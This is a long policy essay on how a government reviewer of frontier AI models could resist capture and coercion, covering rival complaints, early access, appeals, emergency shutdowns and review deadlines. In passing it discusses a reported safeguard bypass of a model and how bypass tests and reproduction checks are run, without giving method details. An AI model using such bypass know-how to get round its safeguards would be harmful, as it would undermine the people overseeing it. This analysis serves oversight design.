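
Rivals have the skill, the computing power and the motive to find dangers that everyone else has missed. Amazon's report on the Fable 5 bypass was one such warning, but it reached the Treasury through a phone call. A better procedure would start with the same warning and work as follows:

1. The company sends its evidence to the reviewer and the affected developer at the same time. Any other official who hears of it must pass it to the reviewer in writing.
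2. The company discloses its competing products, planned launches and investments, when it found the problem, and which officials it has spoken to.
3. It supplies everything needed to repeat the result, including the exact requests, the model version, the number of attempts and the attempts that failed.
4. The reviewer repeats the test on the accused model and on comparable models, including the complainant's own.
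5. The original review continues, and a launch stops only if the reviewer reproduces the danger and explains in writing why a pause is necessary.
6. The reviewer publishes the outcome, without details that would help an attacker.

The number of attempts matters because a model may answer the same request differently each time. A bypass that works once in 10,000 tries is much less useful to most attackers than one that works every time.

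The comparison in step four prevents a company from getting a rival punished for a weakness they share. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind after Amazon's report, but it was defending itself, so a neutral tester would have been more convincing. If Birch complains about Alder, the result should affect the decision roughly like this:

| Which models show the danger | What the reviewer should do |
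|---|---|
| Only Alder's | Pause or limit Alder's release until Alder fixes the problem |
| Alder's and Birch's | Apply the same limits and the same repair date to both |
| Most models already on sale | Set one repair date for everyone, and pause Alder's launch only if its model makes the danger clearly worse |
| None | Close the complaint and say so publicly |

The third outcome needs care because a weakness that every model shares can still be dangerous, and the same bypass may allow a much worse attack with a more capable model.

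Refusing to pause a launch automatically whenever a competitor complains does more to prevent abuse than large fines would. Suppose that delaying Alder by 30 days is worth $200 million to Birch, and that Birch has a one-in-ten chance of a penalty if it invents a complaint. If every complaint stopped the launch, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter Birch. If a complaint stopped the launch only after its result had been reproduced, and a false complaint passed that check 2 per cent of the time, Birch's expected gain would fall to $4 million, and a fine of a little over $40 million would be enough.

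Before a launch, the reviewer can check a reported result without putting the public at risk, because the model isn't available to them yet. After a launch, people remain exposed until the check is finished, so the reviewer would need staff on call who could try to reproduce a serious result within a day. Meanwhile, it could ask the developer to block the kind of request involved, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model.

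### How to keep true warnings coming

Each safeguard in this procedure could also discourage an honest company. Birch may know that its own model has the same flaw and stay silent to avoid step four. If a company reports its own flaw along with a rival's, the reviewer should give it the same time to repair the flaw as everyone else and not penalize it. Independent researchers have no model to compare, so they should be able to skip the steps that make sense only for competitors.

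Penalties should apply only to bad faith, such as inventing a result or leaving out tests that contradicted it, and not to honest mistakes. In the United States, the constitutional right to petition the government also limits penalties for complaints, and courts generally protect even self-interested complaints unless they are baseless. A fine for knowingly making a false statement would be easier to defend than a fine for wanting to delay a competitor, and the violation would be easier to prove.

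A company should also not be able to hold back a warning until the week of a rival's launch. Carrier proposes that drug companies file within a year of discovering a problem, which would be far too slow for AI. Congress could instead require developers to report any serious danger they find in another company's model within a short period, such as 72 hours. The deadline would make late complaints punishable without proof of motive. It would also protect honest companies, since no one could infer a company's motive from a report the law required. The duty would have to be limited to serious dangers, or the reviewer would spend its time on trivial bypasses.

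An honest company might fear a lawsuit for testing another developer's model, because the developer's terms of use may forbid the kind of testing that finds dangers. The law could protect anyone who tests in good faith and reports the result only to the developer and the reviewer. It would not need to protect a company that used the same access to copy the model.

### Who gets the model early

Early access gives competitors another way to benefit from a review. Under Executive Order 14409, the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model early can repair their systems before attackers have it. But a software company on the list might use the extra weeks to improve its products, and a bank that is not on the list stays exposed while its competitors fix their systems. An official who controls the list can offer a place on it as a favour.

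Rival developers are the hardest case. Some of them run cloud services that banks and hospitals depend on, so excluding them from early access would leave many other organisations at risk. They could receive this access through a separate security team that may use the model only to find and fix weaknesses, with logs that the reviewer can inspect. Their model builders should not see anything before everyone else does.

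The fairest way to choose partners is to publish criteria and admit everyone who meets them, for example every company that processes payments for more than five million people. But a longer list is less secure. If each partner had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 per cent with 20 partners and 39 per cent with 500. A small bank or hospital may not need access to the model. The developer or the reviewer could, with permission, use the model to check the organisation's systems and send it a list of weaknesses to repair. Software makers could get the same service for products that many organisations use.

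Partners' names might help attackers choose targets, so the reviewer could reasonably keep them secret until launch. It has less reason to hide the criteria or the number of applicants it turned away. Rejected applicants should get reasons, because otherwise nobody could tell a security decision from a commercial favour.

### Influence on the rules themselves

A company that helped decide what counts as dangerous may be able to influence a rival's review without complaining about the rival. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, known as agenda-setting. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control over information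 in 9.

These are the impressions of a small group of experts and do not measure how often companies succeeded. The experts mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. That is closer to capture by developers than to rivals blocking one another, so a review designed to guard only against hostile competitors would miss much of what worried the experts.

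Public consultations seem a less likely route to capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from universities, governments and civil society groups. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But the study covers only comments, and companies that can arrange a meeting with regulators may not bother to put their best arguments in a public comment.

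This is a reason to discuss tests in public, where other people can answer the companies. The reviewer could publish draft tests that are safe to reveal, log meetings about them, and pay universities to check the companies' technical claims. Outside experts with security clearance could check claims about classified tests. Anyone who proposed a test would also have to state which models had already passed it and how long a new developer would need to prepare. The engineers Birch lends to the panel could still propose the trial that Birch has completed and that would take Alder four months, but they would have to disclose both facts before the panel voted.

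## Limit what the reviewer may demand and give the developer an appeal

Even with no rivals involved, a reviewer could refuse Alder's model for no good reason, or approve it in return for a favour. Congress can make this harder by specifying in law when the reviewer may refuse a model, what it may demand and where the developer can appeal. Congress also has to restrict the other laws that officials could use to stop a release, or they will use those laws to bypass the reviewer.

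### Say what counts as failing

If a law let the reviewer refuse any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to national security", a developer would have almost no grounds to challenge a refusal in court. A better law would state which models need review, which dangers the reviewer tests for, and which test results permit a refusal.

Suppose the danger is that a model helps untrained people grow a pathogen. The reviewer could test novices on harmless laboratory tasks, and the rule could let the reviewer refuse release if the model raises their success rate by more than five percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, five might succeed without the model and ten with it. The increase is ten points, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be nothing or almost five times the limit. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates,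 the margin would shrink to about five points, just enough to show that the model exceeded the limit.

The law therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that its model is safe, a reviewer can block almost any model by running a trial too small to prove safety. If the reviewer must prove danger, small trials will let some dangerous models through. One compromise is to let the developer offer a model to vetted customers after an inconclusive trial, but not publish its weights, while the reviewer runs a larger trial.

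The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If the reviewer compared each model with the one before it, five models in a row could each add four points and pass, for a total of 20. Comparing every model with what people can do without AI avoids this.

Published criteria will sometimes fail to cover a new danger. The reviewer should then be able to add a criterion immediately through a temporary rule, which lapses unless the reviewer holds a public consultation. The rule should apply to every developer, so that the reviewer cannot easily use it to punish one company.

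*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, because constitutional rights to a fair procedure may depend on it. A developer has a much stronger claim if the law is worded so that the reviewer "shall" approve any model that does not fail, rather than "may" approve it.

### Keep the questions secret, but not the rules

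Some test questions have to stay secret because developers could otherwise game the test and because a few questions would help an attacker. But secrecy lets a reviewer give Alder a harder test than Birch without anyone noticing. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outsider with the right expertise can catch an error.

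The reviewer can usually publish the dangers it tests for, the pass mark and the scoring method without revealing the questions. If even the pass mark would help an attacker, the reviewer can seal the criteria in advance. It would put the questions, scoring rules and pass mark in a file, run the file through a hash function and publish the resulting hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. A judge could later check that the reviewer had used the original criteria. A dishonest official could seal several versions and produce whichever one suited him, so the law should allow only one sealed version at a time. Sealing also does not ensure that the criteria are fair.

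Hiding the developer's name helps mainly with scoring. One team could run the tests and remove names from the answers before a second team scores them. The first team could mix in answers from models that the reviewer had already approved. If the scorers failed those answers, the standard would have changed. Scorers might still recognise a model by its style, and the officials who make the final decision will know which developer is waiting to launch.

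Outside auditors with security clearance could examine the rest. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But several depend on the Pentagon, which has been in a dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026. At least one auditor should therefore report to another institution, such as Congress or the court that hears appeals.

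A developer whose model fails also needs to know why, or it can neither repair the fault nor contest the result. Its cleared engineers and lawyers should see the questions the model failed. The reviewer can then retire those questions, though it loses some test material by doing so.

### Borrow the wording of the land-permit cases

The *Nollan* decision required a condition on a building permit to serve the same purpose as the restriction it replaced. In three later cases, the Supreme Court dealt with ways a government might get around that rule.

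Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing supply store in Tigard, Oregon. The city agreed on condition that she give it land beside a creek for a public greenway and a cycle path. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the court accepted that a bigger store would mean more rainwater run-off and more traffic, so both demands were connected to real problems. But the city had not explained why flood control required a public greenway rather than a private one, and it had found only that the path "could" offset some of the traffic. The court required "rough proportionality" between the condition and the harm, based on an individual assessment of the project.

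*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) concerned a Florida landowner who wanted to build on 3.7 acres, partly wetland, and offered to leave about 11 acres undeveloped. Officials wanted him to build on only one acre, or else pay to improve public wetlands miles away. He refused both, and they denied the permit. The court ruled that the test applies even when the applicant refuses a demand and so gives up nothing. It also ruled, by five votes to four, that the test applies to demands for money.

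In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a Californian had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 to put a prefabricated house on his land. The county argued that the test did not apply because its legislature had set the fee for everyone, so no official had singled him out. The court unanimously disagreed, but left open how closely a standard fee must match the effects of each project.

These cases interpret the constitutional ban on taking private property without compensation. They do not govern software, and a developer should not expect a court to extend them to a model licence. But Congress can put the same ideas into a statute, which would bind the reviewer whatever the Constitution requires. It could allow a condition only if:

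1. it is of a kind listed in the statute;
2. it reduces a danger that tests found in this particular model;
3. it is roughly proportionate to that danger, for reasons the reviewer has given in writing;
4. no milder measure would reduce the danger as well.

Following *Koontz*, the limits should cover demands for money, property and services as well as changes to the model, and they should apply whether or not the developer agrees to the demand. The list of permitted conditions could be short: repairing a safeguard, switching off a dangerous feature, restricting who may use the model, keeping its weights private, reporting misuse, and giving the government limited access.

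A closed list could make models less safe by leaving out useful remedies that nobody predicted. The law could let a judge approve an unlisted condition once the reviewer has explained how it would reduce a danger in the model. The law should also forbid the reviewer to accept unrelated offers from developers. Otherwise an official could hint at what he wanted and wait for the company to volunteer it. For example, outsiders cannot tell whose idea it was for Anthropic to promise computing power in June.

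### Four conditions tested

| Condition | Connected to a danger in the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a safeguard that testers bypassed | Yes | Allowed if the repair is proportionate |
| Pay 5 per cent of revenue to the Treasury | No | Forbidden |
| Change how the model answers political questions | No | Forbidden |
| Give government agencies access | Depends on the use | Allowed for testing and repairing systems |

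The repair can also go too far. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June stopped the reported bypass but also blocked more harmless coding requests. A reviewer would have to show that the extra safety justified blocking them. The reviewer should not be allowed to demand a safeguard that nobody can ever bypass, because imposing a condition that no developer can meet amounts to a refusal. If the model is too dangerous without such a safeguard, the reviewer should refuse it openly and give reasons.

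The payment fails because money for the Treasury does not make the model safer. *Sheetz* suggests that charging every developer the same 5 per cent would not help. A fee that covers the cost of testing is different, as long as the law sets it in advance and the developer pays it whatever the result.

A demand for different political answers would also raise a constitutional problem. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. She had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Such a threat can be unlawful even when the violations are real, so an official could not defend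 a political demand by pointing to a genuine fault in the model. The ruling also helps a developer if officials pressure its customers or cloud provider instead. But suing for damages is a weak remedy, since an appeals court later found Vullo immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Some demands are harder to classify as political. Officials might reasonably worry about a model that helps people impersonate election officials and send voters false polling dates. If Congress wants the reviewer to test for this, it should define the conduct precisely and avoid broader terms such as "misinformation", which officials could apply to their critics.

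Government access is the hardest condition. Executive Order 14409 subjects access to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but does not spell them out. A statute should define them. Evaluators need access to test the model, and agencies may need it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Neither purpose requires unrestricted use of the model for ordinary office work or for spying. An intelligence agency might prefer to exploit a weakness it finds rather than disclose it. The law could confine early access to a separate system, keep logs of every use, and make agencies report the flaws they find to the people who can fix them.

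### Make officials give reasons and log their contacts

A refusal should name the danger, give the test result, compare the model with others and explain why a milder measure would not work. American procurement law already requires something similar. Before a department excludes a supplier as a security risk, its head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The D.C. Circuit sets out these rules in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

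A refusal should have no legal effect until the developer has received the reasons for it. Reasons written afterwards are much less useful, because officials can look for whatever justifies a decision they have already made. In a related case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

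Contact logs would record who spoke to the reviewer about a pending model, when, and what they asked for. They should include calls and private messages from the White House, members of Congress, the developer and its rivals. The FCC already requires companies that lobby it privately on many pending matters to file a summary, usually within two working days.

There is a precedent for including the White House, even though the president can now dismiss the reviewer. In 1992 a committee of senior officials exempted some timber sales in Oregon from the Endangered Species Act. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that the ban on private contacts in formal hearings covers the president and his staff. The president could dismiss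 most of the committee's members at will, so the ruling did not depend on members having job protection. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the ruling, and today's majority might decide that such a ban intrudes on the president's authority. A duty to disclose contacts interferes less than a ban, so it should be legally safer.

The president should stay free to discuss the standard that applies to all models, so the log matters most when he or his staff name a particular model.

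Officials can keep a contact out of the reviewer's log by not writing it down or by calling the developer directly. Developers should keep their own log of any official who mentions a pending review, and file it under seal with the appeal court. If Alder records a call that is missing from the reviewer's log, an investigator knows which official to question. Filing under seal lets a frightened company record evidence without starting a public fight. A developer could invent a call, so a false entry should carry the same penalty as any other false statement to a court.

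Inspectors general could compare the two logs to check whether some developers wait longer than others. Unlike outside researchers, they can usually see classified files. But Trump has dismissed many of them without the required notice, so the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, should receive the same records.

The reviewer's own staff are the people most likely to notice improper pressure. Federal law protects most civil servants who report wrongdoing, but it excludes employees of intelligence agencies such as the NSA, who have a separate and generally weaker process. The president can probably now dismiss the members who lead the board that hears many of the other complaints. A review law could cover every evaluator, including contractors and staff on loan from intelligence agencies, and let anyone who suffers retaliation go straight to a federal court. Evaluators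 should be able to report when their managers want to approve a dangerous model or are holding back a safe one. Classified details would go to cleared investigators or congressional committees, not to the press.

### Give the developer a fast appeal

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem with film censorship. In Maryland, cinemas needed a licence from a state board to show a film. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it to the board, although the state agreed that the board would have licensed it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the court overturned his conviction because the procedure put too much of the burden on the exhibitor. In the only reported case that recorded how long an appeal took, the film's distributor waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final one.

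The court required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected by the constitution. The censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and may block the film only briefly before a judge rules. The judge must then decide promptly.

Courts have not settled whether these rules bind an AI reviewer. Mark and Scher think that the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to permit a licensing scheme with suitable procedures either way. Courts have demanded less of permit systems that do not judge the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld permits for large gatherings in parks without requiring the city to go to court itself, partly because the city had clear grounds for refusal, a deadline and a duty to explain. A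 reviewer that tests for help with pathogens might fall somewhere between the two cases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues for including free speech protections regardless. This seems right because most of them also make extortion harder.

Copying *Freedman* exactly could be dangerous, though, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, while a film that a court wrongly allows can do only limited harm. The reviewer could be required to prove only that the model failed the published test, not that a disaster would follow. The model would stay unreleased during a short appeal.

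Anthropic's lawsuits show how long a challenge can take without special rules for speed. The Pentagon had acted under two supply chain laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court refused on 8 April, after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a conflict. It agreed to speed up the case but did not rule until 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed. That is more than three times as long as the longest appeal in the earlier estimate of what a delay is worth.

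The results were also hard to predict. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that officials had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before they labelled it a risk, and that they now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit, ruling under the other law, found "ample support" for the exclusion, with one judge dissenting. It accepted that the Pentagon could worry about restrictions built into Claude, and held that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

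Both courts took the security argument seriously, and it has some force. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, but argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to what the military needs from a critical supplier. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The D.C. Circuit ruling may make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That matters for model review because publicity is one of a developer's few defences against a private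 demand.

A review law could name a single court to hear appeals, with security-cleared judges and technical advisers, and require a ruling within about two weeks. The judges would check whether the reviewer had followed its published criteria and treated similar models alike, and whether the evidence supported the result. They would not have to decide for themselves how dangerous the model was. If the test scores were in doubt, the court could order a second laboratory to repeat the test.

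The court should also be able to order a model's release. If it could only send the decision back, a hostile reviewer could refuse again for a new reason and force the developer to file another appeal. After losing, the reviewer should be able to raise a new objection only if it has new evidence. Allowing objections based on new evidence protects the public if someone discovers a serious danger late.

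### Stop other powers from becoming a second veto

None of these limits would have applied to the June directive against Anthropic, which relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's exemption from the usual rules on hearings and judicial review has exceptions in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), but they mainly concern penalties. A company may therefore get a hearing before it pays a fine for disobeying an order, but not if it obeys. The exemption dates back to at least 1979, when, as the National Academies noted, that year's export law was the only major law to shield the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review.

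Courts can still hear claims that an official violated the constitution or acted entirely outside the law. But in 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company, which had built its product on Fable, made the second kind of claim, arguing that the directive exceeded the export control law. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

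The legal argument against Lutnick's letter was plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. Users also receive Fable's answers, not its weights or code, and the department had earlier said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as an export. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. But Anthropic had to switch off its models within hours, long before a judge could consider any of this, so the weakness of the letter's legal basis gave the company little protection.

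Congress could make the review law the only route for stopping a release because of the dangers that the reviewer tests for. It would have to name the export control and emergency economic laws specifically, because officials would otherwise argue that those laws still applied. Each power also has legitimate uses that Congress should keep:

| Power | Keep | Forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licences for sending weights abroad, and bans on named countries or users | A ban so broad that the developer must withdraw the model at home |
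| Procurement | Choosing another supplier, and excluding a model from sensitive systems | Making contractors drop the developer in unrelated work |
| Investigations | Inquiries into fraud, privacy or other offences | Holding up a release until the inquiry ends |

Congress could restore ordinary judicial review of any export-control order that restricts access to an AI model. Judges could read intelligence reports in private. An order that would force a developer to withdraw a model from American users should go to the review court at once, whatever officials call it.

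The California court made a similar distinction in procurement. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but did not accept that the Pentagon could bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

Investigations are the hardest to control. An official can put pressure on a developer by opening several inquiries into it, without blocking its model, and no sensible law would exempt a developer from consumer protection rules because it had a launch planned. Congress could require investigators to log contacts with the White House about any developer under review, and let the review court examine claims of retaliation. Even then, an official could pursue just one company for an offence that many commit.

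Some emergencies require action before a normal review could finish, such as the discovery that a model already on sale gives reliable instructions for attacking hospitals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power is worth having, but officials could use it to veto models quickly and bypass the limits that the rest of the law places on vetoes.

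The procurement law is a poor guide here. In urgent cases it lets a department act first and notify the supplier "as soon as practicable" afterwards, which could mean almost any time. An emergency order against a model should instead:

- identify a specific and imminent danger of death or serious damage;
- cover every model that the government knows poses the same danger;
- reach the developer and the review court together, with written reasons and the evidence;
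- use the narrowest measure that works, such as blocking one feature;
- expire after seven days unless a judge extends it;
- end once the danger does, with no other conditions.

A judge could extend the order for as long as the danger lasted, so a developer could not wait a week and switch a dangerous model back on. Officials would also need the power to act before they had identified every similar model, and to add the others as they found them. The requirement to cover those models would still discourage officials from declaring a false emergency, because an official who wanted a favour from Alder might have to shut down Birch's model too.

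## Set the deadline and what happens when it passes

The duty to give reasons and the right to a fast appeal apply only after a refusal, so a reviewer can avoid both by never refusing. If the law sets no deadline, an official who wants a favour from Alder can leave its model in the queue and say that testing continues, and Alder will have no decision to appeal. American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they usually give it a lot of time first.

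*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) points out that agencies shape policy by delaying decisions as well as by making them, and that the usual ways of controlling agencies, such as budgets and appointments, may do little about delay. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve the others. An outsider cannot tell from one unfinished review whether the reviewer is being thorough or stalling.

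A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes, which is a weakness of the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409.

### Four default rules

A law that gives the reviewer a deadline, such as 30 days, also needs a default rule for when the reviewer misses it.

| Default rule | Who gains from an unfinished review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release permitted | The developer of a dangerous model | The public may get a model that nobody has fully tested |
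| Release forbidden | Officials and rivals who want a delay | The deadline puts no pressure on the reviewer |
| Release to restricted users | Nobody gains as much | It is hard on developers who publish their weights |
| Automatic referral to a court | Whoever has the better case on the evidence so far | The judge has to act on incomplete tests |

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was still off the American market in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The next year Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval. Kelsey's delays protected many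 children, but a corrupt official would use the same tactic. A law that forbids it therefore has to give honest reviewers another way to get more time.

Allowing release by default when the deadline passes would be risky for AI even if nobody cheated. If 40 developers each submit one model a year, the reviewer runs late on one in ten, and one model in 20 is dangerous, a dangerous model would reach the public before its review was complete about once every five years. It would probably happen more often than that, because dangerous models are likely to take longer to test.

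Forbidding release by default avoids this, but it lets the official who is stalling Alder continue to do so after the 30-day deadline passes.

Restricted release is a better starting point for most models. Alder could sell vetted customers access through its own servers but could not publish the weights. If those customers brought in 40 per cent of the expected revenue, a delay that would otherwise cost $33 million a day would cost about $20 million a day, so the official's approval would be worth less to Alder. The law would have to set the criteria for customers in advance, as it should for early access. A developer whose whole business is publishing weights would gain little from this rule, which is a reason to limit how long the restriction lasts.

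A court can provide that limit. At the deadline, Alder could begin its restricted release, and the case would go automatically to the review court. Full release would follow 14 days later unless the judge found a good reason to wait. The judge could not finish the tests but could ask which ones remained, why they were late and what the results so far suggested. If the reviewer thought the model was too dangerous even for vetted customers, it could ask the judge to block the restricted release before it began.

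The referral should happen even if neither side asks for it. Otherwise, a reviewer captured by Alder could let the deadline pass on purpose, and the model would go on sale without anyone signing an approval. An independent laboratory should give the judge its own opinion of the unfinished results.

### Merger review as a working example

American merger law has used a fixed waiting period for half a century. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. An agency that wants to look further sends a demand for information called a second request. The companies must comply and then usually wait another 30 days. After that, an agency that still objects has to ask a judge to stop the merger.

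The agencies send second requests in only a few per cent of cases, so most companies have an answer within about a month. The deadline constrains the agencies less in difficult cases. A second request can cover so many documents that companies need months to comply. The agencies also ask companies to sign timing agreements, which commit the companies to waiting longer than the law requires. Companies often sign because the agency might otherwise sue at once. A buyer can also withdraw its notification and file again, which gives the agency a second 30 days and may spare the buyer a second request.

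All this can help both sides finish an honest investigation. But a developer that agrees to extra time may be as reluctant as OpenAI was when it held back GPT-5.6. A review law could cap voluntary extensions at 30 days in total and require the reviewer to publish each one, with the name of whoever asked for it.

Treating silence as permission is also riskier for AI models than for mergers, because no one can recall published weights. After a merger, the agencies can still sue and ask a court to break up the company, although this is difficult.

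### What deadlines did to drug approvals

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted a target of finishing 90 per cent of its reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. After 1997, Congress and the agency cut the 12 months to 10. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. When a review ran late, the drug still stayed off the market, but the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

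Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that about 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the published correction still showed a large gap, with rates of 15 per cent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent for 226 others.

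FDA data on the same numbers of drugs show smaller differences:

| | Approved near a deadline (88 drugs) | Other drugs (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If deadlines had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap in withdrawals at least this large about 19 per cent of the time. Some drugs had both problems, and counting each drug once gives a problem rate of 15 per cent for drugs approved near a deadline and 10 per cent for the others. The two sides therefore agreed on the rate for drugs approved near a deadline but disagreed on the rate for the others.

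In the later study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked first at when the FDA made its decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced, so the reviewers were very probably responding to them. Once they had missed a deadline, they had much less reason to hurry.

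The study then examined the safety of 337 drugs, allowing for differences such as the disease treated and whether the drug had priority. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found errors in the data and said the analysis had omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) examined 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* and again found no link with the timing of approval. Priority drugs were more likely to receive warnings after approval, perhaps because doctors knew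 less about such new treatments.

An earlier paper by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings after the 1992 law. That is somewhat reassuring about the law as a whole, but it doesn't show whether decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline were worse than others.

The FDA's economists were defending their agency, and Carpenter was defending a published result. Withdrawals are also so rare that a few drugs can change the result. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but much weaker evidence that this made drugs less safe.

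Removing the deadlines might not stop the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no rule requires it. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.64 per cent of approvals, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, especially in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. The paper found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated. However, reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of safety, because popular drugs attract more of them.

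### Faster approval also saved lives

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn caused a loss of at most 56,000 years, deliberately taking a pessimistic view by attributing every such withdrawal to the law and assuming that the drugs had helped nobody. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is 2.5 times that loss.

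The benefit is less certain than these numbers suggest, because the researchers converted it from estimates of economic value instead of counting patients saved. They also left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a long review is the safe choice. A delayed model might have found flaws in hospital software or helped researchers develop a treatment.

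The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest for the worst harms. A bad drug injures people one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause more harm than many years of faster launches had prevented. Reviewers therefore can't use the average result for drugs to decide how much time to spend on a model that may be dangerous in this way.

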